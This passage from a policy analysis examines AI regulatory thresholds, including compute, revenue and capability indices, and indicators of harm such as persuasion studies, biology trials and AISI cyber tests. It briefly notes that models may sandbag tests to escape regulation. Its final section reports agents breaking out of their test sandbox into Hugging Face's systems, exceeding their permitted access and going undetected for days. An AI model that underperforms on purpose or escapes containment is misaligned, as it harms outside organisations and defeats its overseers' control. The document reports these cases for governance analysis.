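A sharp threshold also gives companies a reason to stay below it. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* reports concern about a "regulatory cliff", with firms keeping their compute just under 10^26 or arranging their business to stay under $500 million in revenue. Splitting a company would not avoid the revenue threshold, because the revenue of affiliates under common control counts. Turning away customers to avoid paperwork would make little sense for a company growing quickly. The compute threshold is easier to avoid, for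 instance through distillation. New York's legislators covered distillation in the original RAISE Act but later dropped the provision.

### A new laboratory with no revenue

Investors can fund a leading model long before anyone buys it. Suppose the new laboratory in the table raises $3 billion and begins training in early 2027. At Heim and Koessler's price, 4 × 10^26 FLOP costs about $280 million. The laboratory releases a very capable model in September 2027 and earns $300 million by the end of the year and $2 billion in 2028.

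In California it becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run in which it intends to use that much compute. When it releases the model, it must publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and it may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks or punish certain employees who raise concerns about them.

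The heavier duties depend on revenue in the previous calendar year, so they begin only in January 2029, sixteen months after the release. Until then the laboratory does not have to publish a safety framework or summaries of its catastrophic-risk tests, or send the state quarterly assessments of the dangers of using the model internally. The civil penalties in SB 53 and in the amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, apply only to large developers, so the attorney general could not use them against the laboratory even if it broke the basic rules.

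The laboratory had $3 billion in the bank, so the result has little to do with its ability to pay. If a large technology company had owned the laboratory, the parent's revenue would have counted and the full duties would have applied from the start. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would also have covered the laboratory, because its $280 million of compute is well above their $100 million threshold. By replacing the spending threshold with a revenue threshold, legislators in both states exempted developers that spend heavily before they earn anything.

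California's legislators acknowledged part of this gap. They found that models that are behind the frontier or come from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, which may require more legislation. They also told the Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to recommend changes so that "large frontier developer" covers "well-resourced" developers. Funds raised or money spent would fit that description better than revenue. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

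### The California Report

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked the scholars Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to lead a study of how the state should govern AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published in June 2025, distinguishes thresholds based on the developer (such as its revenue or number of employees), the cost of building a model (including compute), the model's measured abilities, and its impact on the public. It advises legislators to choose whichever fits the rule's purpose.

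They recommend against using compute alone, partly because it is a poor guide to risk without information about how people use a model. Like Heim and Koessler, they think that if legislators use compute at all, it works best as a first filter that is easy to apply. They see more promise in tests of dangerous abilities and measures of impact, although they concede that there is no agreement on which tests to trust and that developers who publish their models openly may not know who uses them.

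They also consider general developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable". The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a small firm can build a very influential model, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by conventional measures such as number of employees. Thresholds based on company size might also cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

SB 53 meets some of these objections. Its compute condition excludes a huge company that is only experimenting, because that company would stay below 10^26 operations. Bommasani and colleagues mention revenue as a suitable exemption when the aim is to protect start-ups. But the revenue condition does not answer the DeepSeek objection, because a small company with an influential model is exempt from the heavier duties. It also cannot cover risky models that fall below the compute threshold, and the need to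 cover them was a large part of the reason for the advice against using compute alone.

### Testing the company or the model

Bommasani and colleagues doubt that a company's general characteristics are a good guide to risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan would still base the rules mainly on the company, but they propose using its annual spending on AI research or on compute, which is more closely tied to AI development. (Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office.) They compare company-based rules with the regulation of banks and insurers, whose products also change faster than the law.

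Ball and Ramakrishnan's case begins with OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, shortly before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The model gained much of its ability from reinforcement learning and from the time it spent on each answer. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models in mathematics and programming, and they think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. A company that makes such models would still spend a great deal overall on research and computing.

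They also expect training compute to become harder to define. Regulators will have to decide whether to count failed runs that a developer restarts, or the computing used by a model that keeps learning after release. Another difficulty arises if a covered model designs a more efficient successor that stays below the threshold. States that answer these questions differently could disagree about whether the same model is covered, even if their laws have identical wording. The current definitions don't mention synthetic data, which leaves room for this kind of disagreement.

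Another argument for using a company's spending is that it is known before the company trains its next model. Dangerous abilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess, so a rule triggered by evidence of them would apply too late. Some risks, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or leaking a valuable training method, are also not tied to any one model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that auditors examine a company's safety and security practices as a whole, because risk comes from the combination of its software, hardware and management, and a model can cause harm without being released. Ball and Ramakrishnan are among the paper's many authors, so it is not independent support for their view. The recommendation also concerns what auditors should examine once a company is covered, which leaves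 room for a model-based test of which companies to cover.

The state laws already combine the two approaches. A single model's compute subjects a developer to the rules, but the safety framework that a large developer must publish also covers the security of its unreleased models, its internal management and its own use of its models. The explicit duty to assess internal use goes further than the EU's rules, whose application to internal models is disputed.

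A spending threshold would cover the new laboratory from the year it began training. It would also cover a company that offered five models of 9 × 10^25 FLOP each, a company no state law now covers. It would still miss a dangerous model that a small company built cheaply, for example by distillation or by training on biological data. Regulators would also have to decide which spending counts. A technology group might use the same data centre to train a chatbot, rank search results and serve customers, and would have an incentive to attribute as little of the cost as possible to AI development. Legislators could reduce that problem by counting all spending on computing, but then a cloud provider that trained no models of its own might exceed the threshold.

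## GPT-4.5 and GPT-5: training compute against measured capability

Legislators in the EU and three American states expected models trained with more compute to be more capable. But OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was more capable than GPT-4.5, released that February, and probably used less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). That would make it the only GPT model to use less than its immediate predecessor.

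GPT-5 was the better model. It scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one scale, while GPT-4.5 scores 137.6 and the original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126.2. GPT-4.5 gained 11.4 points over GPT-4 in about two years using much more training compute, and GPT-5 gained another 12.4 points in about five months using less compute than GPT-4.5.

### How certain the estimates are

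OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a figure it inferred from the model's test scores. The newsletter writer tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, puts GPT-4.5 at ten times GPT-4's compute, which would be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The American states' threshold of 10^26 operations lies between these two figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-4.5 exceeded it.

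Epoch AI calls the exact numbers uncertain but thinks GPT-4.5 "very likely" used more compute than GPT-5. Until GPT-5, each main GPT version had used about a hundred times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training alone to continue that pattern.

The comparison covers only the final training run. If experiments count, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because its spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Experiments took up most of its computing in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a threshold based on company spending, and by that measure OpenAI's total would have increased in the year when the final training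 compute of its main model fell.

### Why OpenAI used less

Until 2024, developers typically spent about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on the training that followed it. Around September 2024, researchers found better ways to use reinforcement learning after pre-training, which produced "reasoning" models that work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could now spend $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on later training.

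OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Reinforcement learning requires many experiments and a lot of specially prepared data, and each experiment takes more compute on a large model because the model has to attempt the training tasks repeatedly. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were outperforming OpenAI's at programming. OpenAI therefore did as much reinforcement learning as it could on a smaller model and released that.

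If this explanation is right, the fall in compute was temporary. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase the compute for this later training tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of the pre-training compute, it would match it after eight months, and total training compute would then grow almost as fast. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there appears to be no public estimate of its compute, so the forecast remains untested.

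### Gains that a FLOP count misses

Reinforcement learning is one of several ways to make a model more capable without much more training compute. The table compares these methods with what developers must count under the EU's rules.

| Source of capability | Does the FLOP count include it? |
|---|---|
| Better algorithms | No. They reduce the count for the same capability |
| Reinforcement learning after pre-training | Yes, but the count may rise by 1% when capability rises much more |
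| Training on a stronger model's outputs | Partly. The count includes writing private training data but leaves out training the stronger model |
| More computation at the time of use | No |

Better algorithms have the largest long-run effect on a fixed threshold, and researchers can only estimate their effect roughly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe a model's capability with the equation

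capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the training method. They estimated an average k of 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation differ in size but share a training method. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about six each year (e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168)).

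The plausible range runs from a factor of one, meaning no improvement, to a factor of fifty. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a factor of four a year, while using only the Llama 3.1 models gives a factor of twenty, and Ho and colleagues can't explain the difference. When they tracked the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, they got a factor of nine, with a range from three to forty. They also had to assume that methods improve equally fast for small and large training runs.

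If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six each year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP when the EU's negotiators reached agreement in December 2023 would have taken 1.7 × 10^24 a year later. After three years it would take 4.6 × 10^22, less than half of the 10^23 that the European Commission uses as a rough guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose. Three years is a long extrapolation from such an uncertain rate, but even at a factor of two a year the capability would take only about 10^24 by then. The models just below a fixed threshold therefore become more capable each year.

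Heim and Koessler acknowledged in 2024 that improvements made after pre-training could add as much capability as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute. This is hard to reconcile with their advice to leave fine-tuning out of the count, because a compute count is a poor measure of a step that uses little compute but has a large effect. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-training compute as an example of a proxy that went wrong, since reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use have both become more important.

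Training a model on a stronger model's outputs also makes its training compute ambiguous. Epoch AI leaves open whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train the larger model that generated its data. Ho and colleagues excluded models trained this way from their estimates of algorithmic progress because the compute of the final training run explains too little of their abilities.

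The Epoch index gives a rough idea of how much computation at the time of use improves results on ordinary benchmarks. OpenAI's "Pro" models, which use more computation on each answer, score between 0.3 points (GPT-5) and 3.0 points (GPT-5.5) above the standard versions. The index frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so the largest of these gains equals less than three months of progress. Pistillo and Villalobos's estimates suggest a far larger gain from using hundreds of times the normal amount of computation, but a "Pro" answer probably doesn't use that much.

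### Compute against the Epoch index

Ho and colleagues developed the method behind the index. They assume that each model has a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, both on the same scale, and that a model's result depends on the gap between them:

expected result = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above that difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above scores 88%. The slope is higher for a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard. Ho and colleagues fitted capabilities, difficulties and slopes to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models' capabilities can then be compared even if the models were tested on different benchmarks.

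Because the method makes no assumption about compute, it allows a fair test of whether compute predicts capability. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* reports the relation for individual benchmarks. Above 10^24 FLOP, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. On MATH Level 5 the gain is about 17 points, with much more scatter. On both benchmarks, newer models do better than older ones trained with the same compute.

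Many compute estimates are based on benchmark results, so comparing them with a capability index would be circular. When a developer publishes too little information, Epoch AI infers the compute from the model's test scores. It checked this method on models with known compute and found an average error of a factor of 2.2. For Qwen2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so a regulator relying on the estimate would have wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold.

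The next table therefore contains only models whose compute Epoch AI knows or estimates from other evidence, such as parameter and token counts, hardware, or cost.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 115.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 124.6 |
| Qwen2 72B | June 2024 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 125.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 125.5 |
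| Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 129.1 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 121.0 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.2 |
| Grok-2 | December 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 130.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 141.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129.0 |
| Grok-3 | April 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 139.1 |

Across these eleven models, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of compute is about 0.78, and a tenfold increase in compute goes with about 7 more points. At that rate, OpenAI would have needed nearly fifty times GPT-4.5's compute to reach GPT-5's score through scale alone. These figures are only a rough guide because the selection of models is small and unsystematic.

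The three Llama models are the clearest evidence that compute itself matters, because Meta trained them with much the same methods. The largest used 53 times as much compute as the smallest and scores 13.6 points higher. Other pairs in the table show how much the method matters. Two months after Llama 3.1 405B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B matched it with about a fifth of the compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, scores 2.7 points above Grok-3 with less than a tenth of the compute, though Epoch AI's estimate of Claude's compute ranges widely, from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26.

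No compute estimates appear to be public for the closed frontier models of 2026. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP stops in mid-2025, but its index extends to August 2026, when Claude Fable 5 had the top score, 162.5. Nobody outside the companies can check whether the relation in the table still holds for the models that regulators care about most.

### Hooker's objection and the reply

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that regulators who set a threshold overestimate how well they can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. Heim and Koessler replied that she overlooked the modest role of thresholds as a first filter and misdescribed the laws that already used them.

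Much of what has happened since Hooker's paper supports her argument. Reasoning models appeared within months of it, and the share of capability that comes from pre-training fell. The remaining counterargument is that the largest training runs still produce most frontier models, so a compute filter will catch the models that matter even if compute is a poor way to rank them.

Ten models in turn held the index's top score between March 2023 and June 2025, from GPT-4 to o3-pro. Epoch AI places nine of them above 10^25 FLOP, if o3-pro counts as a version of o3. It thinks the tenth, o1-mini, was probably below. But only the GPT-4 estimate is based on training hardware and time. Epoch AI inferred most of the others from the models' performance and their developers' computing resources, so they are only a partial check on whether compute tracks capability.

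Most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI, while the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. Three times GPT-4's compute is 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but below the American states' threshold, so the states' threshold would have missed most of these models. Grok-3 used more compute than any other model with a numerical estimate on Epoch AI's list, yet it scored below o1, which was released four months earlier.

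Imperfect evidence still supports using training compute as a filter at 10^25 FLOP, but a filter at 10^26 looks doubtful. The case for a filter doesn't justify using compute to decide which of two covered models deserves closer attention.

### Measuring capability directly

An alternative is to test the models and designate those that do best. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI by its capabilities because these are more directly related to risk than computation or spending. They concede that these proxies are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies, which explains why legislators prefer them. Tests can also stop working quickly, as happened in 2026.

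Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues still ranked it among the hardest benchmarks, but warned that their method probably overestimated the difficulty of new benchmarks because few models had yet done well on them. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. A saturated test can't distinguish a leading model from a better one. The score came from a corrected version of the set, because Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

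SWE-bench Verified, the test of repairing real software that Hobbhahn and colleagues wanted in their capability score, failed for a different reason. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI had audited 138 of the 500 problems, ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59% of them (about 82) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Frontier models had also seen some of the problems in training. Faulty tests lower a score and exposure in training raises it, so a regulator could not correct the result without repeating the audit.

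Hobbhahn and colleagues propose retiring a benchmark when the best models approach the maximum score. This rule would have detected the saturation of FrontierMath but not the faults in SWE-bench Verified, because those faults kept even a model that solved every task correctly from reaching the maximum.

Models can also detect a test, for example from the tidy wording of a benchmark question, and may then behave differently than they would for an ordinary user. Brundage and colleagues expect more capable systems to be more likely to do badly on purpose. Such underperformance matters most when a low score exempts a model from regulation. Developers also influence scores without deception, because scores depend on the prompt, the software around the model and the computation allowed for each answer.

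Combining many benchmarks into one index helps against saturation, because its maintainers can add harder tests as models approach the maximum score on older ones. It also dilutes the effect of a single faulty test. But splitting one benchmark into two halves would make it count twice, even though no model had changed. A single score also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test that involves images.

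### Within a year of the best

Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad suite of general capability benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a similar definition that compares a new model with all models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. A regulator could apply this kind of definition without knowing a model's compute, so it would work for the closed models of 2026.

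The Epoch index can replace the suite of benchmarks. In mid-August 2026, the best model from a year earlier was GPT-5, so any model scoring at least 150.0 qualified. Epoch AI lists 41 such models from ten developers, including the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Brundage and colleagues limit their auditing proposal to models whose parameters are not public, which would remove some of these. Claude Opus 4.5 missed the threshold by 0.03 points, although its 90% interval ran from 148.0 to 152.7. As with compute, a model near the threshold may fall on either side by chance.

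The line also moves every time a former leader turns one year old. On 7 October 2026 it rose to 150.3, the score of GPT-5 Pro, and GPT-5 dropped out of the category. On 18 November it rose to 153.1, the score of Gemini 3 Pro. That excluded Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had been out for only five months and whose capabilities had not changed. Hacker and colleagues raise this objection to the EU's comparison with the most advanced models. A regulator could avoid the problem by keeping a model in the category once it has qualified, but the list would then grow every year.

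The number of covered models also depends on the pace of progress. When the best score rises by 14 points a year, a model can be 14 points behind and still qualify. If progress slowed to 2 points a year, only models within 2 points of the best would qualify. Brundage and colleagues recognise that a slowdown would leave very few systems in scope, so they want any legal threshold of this kind to be easy to change.

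A capability score is available only after training, so a regulator could use compute to decide which training runs to follow. It could then use test results to designate efficient models that the compute filter missed and exempt large ones that turned out to be mediocre. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving knowledgeable regulators the power to grant such exemptions quickly.

Even a perfect measure of general capability would miss some dangerous models, because a system trained on certain kinds of data can be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly on general benchmarks. Brundage and colleagues would allow several thresholds, one for general capability and others for specific risks, and crossing any one of them would trigger an audit.

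## Which indicators track harm: persuasion, biology, cyber tests and the incidents of 2026

General benchmarks rank models by ability, but regulators worry about particular harms, such as a model swaying voters, helping someone make a dangerous virus or breaking into a company's network. Researchers have tested for each of these more directly. The persuasion experiments are the most useful for judging training compute as an indicator, because only they compared many models of very different sizes.

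### Persuasion and training compute

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. A model's effect is the difference between the average final rating of the people who talked with it and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

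Each tenfold increase in pre-training compute was associated with 1.59 more points of persuasion (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). Companies train their models differently after pre-training, which could hide or exaggerate the effect of compute, so Hackenburg and colleagues gave identical further training to a set of open models with half a billion to 405 billion parameters. Among these models, persuasion rose 1.83 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Among models that companies had finished with their own methods, it rose 0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85), so compute did not reliably predict how persuasive those models were.

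Four of the companies' models illustrate the problem.

| Model | Estimated pre-training compute (FLOP) | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 3.8 × 10^25 | 8.62 |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 9.05 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 10.51 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 3.8 × 10^25 | 11.76 |

The compute figures are outside estimates, and the one for GPT-4.5 is about three times Epoch AI's. But the two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, and they differ more in persuasiveness than any other pair in the table. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, a developer would need about 160 times as much compute to get the same gain from scale.

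Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. The chatbot then wrote at least twelve replies at each turn, and the second model picked one. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B took about a fiftieth of the training compute estimated for GPT-4o and less than a tenth of the EU's cut-off. Choosing among replies doesn't add to its training compute.

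The result is a little less alarming than it sounds, because the model that chose the replies was a version of GPT-4o. Someone repeating this with a small model on a laptop would need another way to choose replies. Training the chatbot to copy earlier successful conversations, which needs no second model, had no reliable effect on persuasion.

Models were also more persuasive when prompted to concentrate on facts and evidence. Their average effect was 10.60 points, against 8.34 when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Any customer could write the few sentences that produced this 27% gain. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added only 0.43 points.

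In an earlier experiment, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) showed 25,982 people messages written by 24 models and found that the leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Much of the larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, which smaller models could soon do too. In the 2025 study, conversation was more persuasive than a single message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. The gain from compute is clearer in conversation, but it is still too small for a compute cut-off to separate persuasive models from unpersuasive ones.

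### AI against expert persuaders

The number of factual claims a model makes is a better guide to how persuasive it is. In the 2025 study, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published June 2026) tested this explanation by comparing AI models with human persuaders. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, and the models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

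| Opponent | Opponent's effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours on average and could win up to £1,000. The AI still won, probably because of its speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted AI.

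Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Counting only accurate claims lowered this to 75%, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. In the 2025 study, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to use information and 78% of the time otherwise.

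A regulator could easily count claims in a sample of conversations, but a good encyclopedia would also score highly, so the count makes sense only for a model that someone has asked to persuade. The count also depends on the product, since a company could make its chatbot less persuasive by limiting the length of replies, without changing the model. The 2026 study does not show how much compute contributed to the AI models' lead, because all the models it included were advanced.

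The strongest evidence that these effects extend beyond survey answers comes from an experiment in which participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with an AI gave 21.3 pence more than a control group, while those who had talked with professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more. The fundraisers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

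In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The participants were paid volunteers who talked for a median of 14 minutes, and few voters may want to discuss policy with a chatbot for that long.

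### A laboratory trial with novices

In biology, the measurement closest to harm is a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. The trial ran from June to August 2025, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

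The core sequence consisted of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed it. The result is compatible with anything from a large reduction in success with AI to a 2.6-fold increase.

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues had assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. With success so rare, their own later calculation gave the trial only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The other results lean towards a small benefit:

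- In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group took about six days less on average.
- More of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.
- A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

These models did very well on written biology tests, sometimes better than experts, but helped beginners at most modestly in the lab. They often gave wrong answers on the DNA task, and beginners were poorly placed to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A regulator that had designated models in 2025 on written biology scores alone would probably have overestimated how much they helped beginners.

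The trial provides little evidence about the models of late 2026. Its participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the result to estimate the worst case at the frontier. It also provides no evidence about trained biologists, who may gain more from the same model because they can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. The trial compared people with and without AI rather than different models, so it does not test compute or general capability as an indicator.

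Another result suggests that AI helps more at the planning stage. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often before their release, found that AI made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The two figures come from different tasks and aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that testing written plans gives a higher estimate of danger than testing finished work.

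Laboratory trials are slow, which limits their use for designation. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to be public, so a regulator judging those models has only written tests and the companies' own assessments.

### The length of cyber tasks

AISI measures a model's cyber ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. Its testers give each model a set of self-contained security problems and estimate the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. Every model gets at most 2.5 million tokens per task to keep the results comparable over time.

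In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The first rate means growth of about 2.8 times a year, and the second almost six times. Two models of spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than both trends predicted. AISI said it was unclear whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

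The longest problem in the set AISI used takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so AISI could no longer measure how long a task the model could handle.

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which simulate whole company networks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one called The Last Ones. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to build, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). On 1 December 2026, AISI announced the results for three OpenAI models.

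| Model | Completed runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The median cost of a success was $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the network had no defenders responding to the attack and that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The result is therefore good evidence of what the models can do against an undefended network, but weaker evidence of what a criminal could do with the public version against a well-defended company.

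A cyber test is a much more direct indicator of harm than compute or a general benchmark, but it has two practical weaknesses. Scores can jump from zero to perfect between one model and the next, so a cut-off gives almost no warning. The result also depends on when and how the regulator tests. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a cyber range that no model had completed before, and AISI found that recent models gain the most from a larger token budget. A regulator that tested a model only once, at release, with a small budget would underestimate its abilities.

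AISI's results also cannot settle whether compute predicts cyber ability, because the training compute of these models is not public.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing a large group of its agents for cyber ability when they broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more powerful, unreleased model took part. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the unreleased model was the main driver. OpenAI (2026) said it had no plans to release that model soon.

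This is the best public case for checking the indicators against actual harm, although OpenAI said its products and customers' data were unaffected.

A compute threshold would have covered the main model, along with dozens of others. The model was "comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol" (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents*), and both probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, as nearly all leading models do. Even so, the EU's duties might not have applied to the model while it stayed inside the company.

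Reach would not have helped as an indicator. The model had no outside users, so any score that gave weight to user numbers would have ranked it below an ordinary chatbot. GPT-5.6 Sol would have ranked high, but its number of users had nothing to do with the intrusion.

Autonomy fits the case better, because the agents worked and coordinated without human direction. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, eight days after the intrusion began, so people were checking the agents' work far too rarely. The agents would have scored high on a count of actions between human checks. But many harmless coding agents also run for hours unsupervised, and without knowing how many, a regulator can't tell whether a cut-off on autonomy would produce a few false alarms or thousands.

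Tool access also fails as an indicator, though less obviously. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet, so an official list of their tools would have made them look well contained. But the agents went beyond what OpenAI permitted. Tool access is a useful indicator only if someone also tests whether the limits hold against a model with strong cyber abilities.

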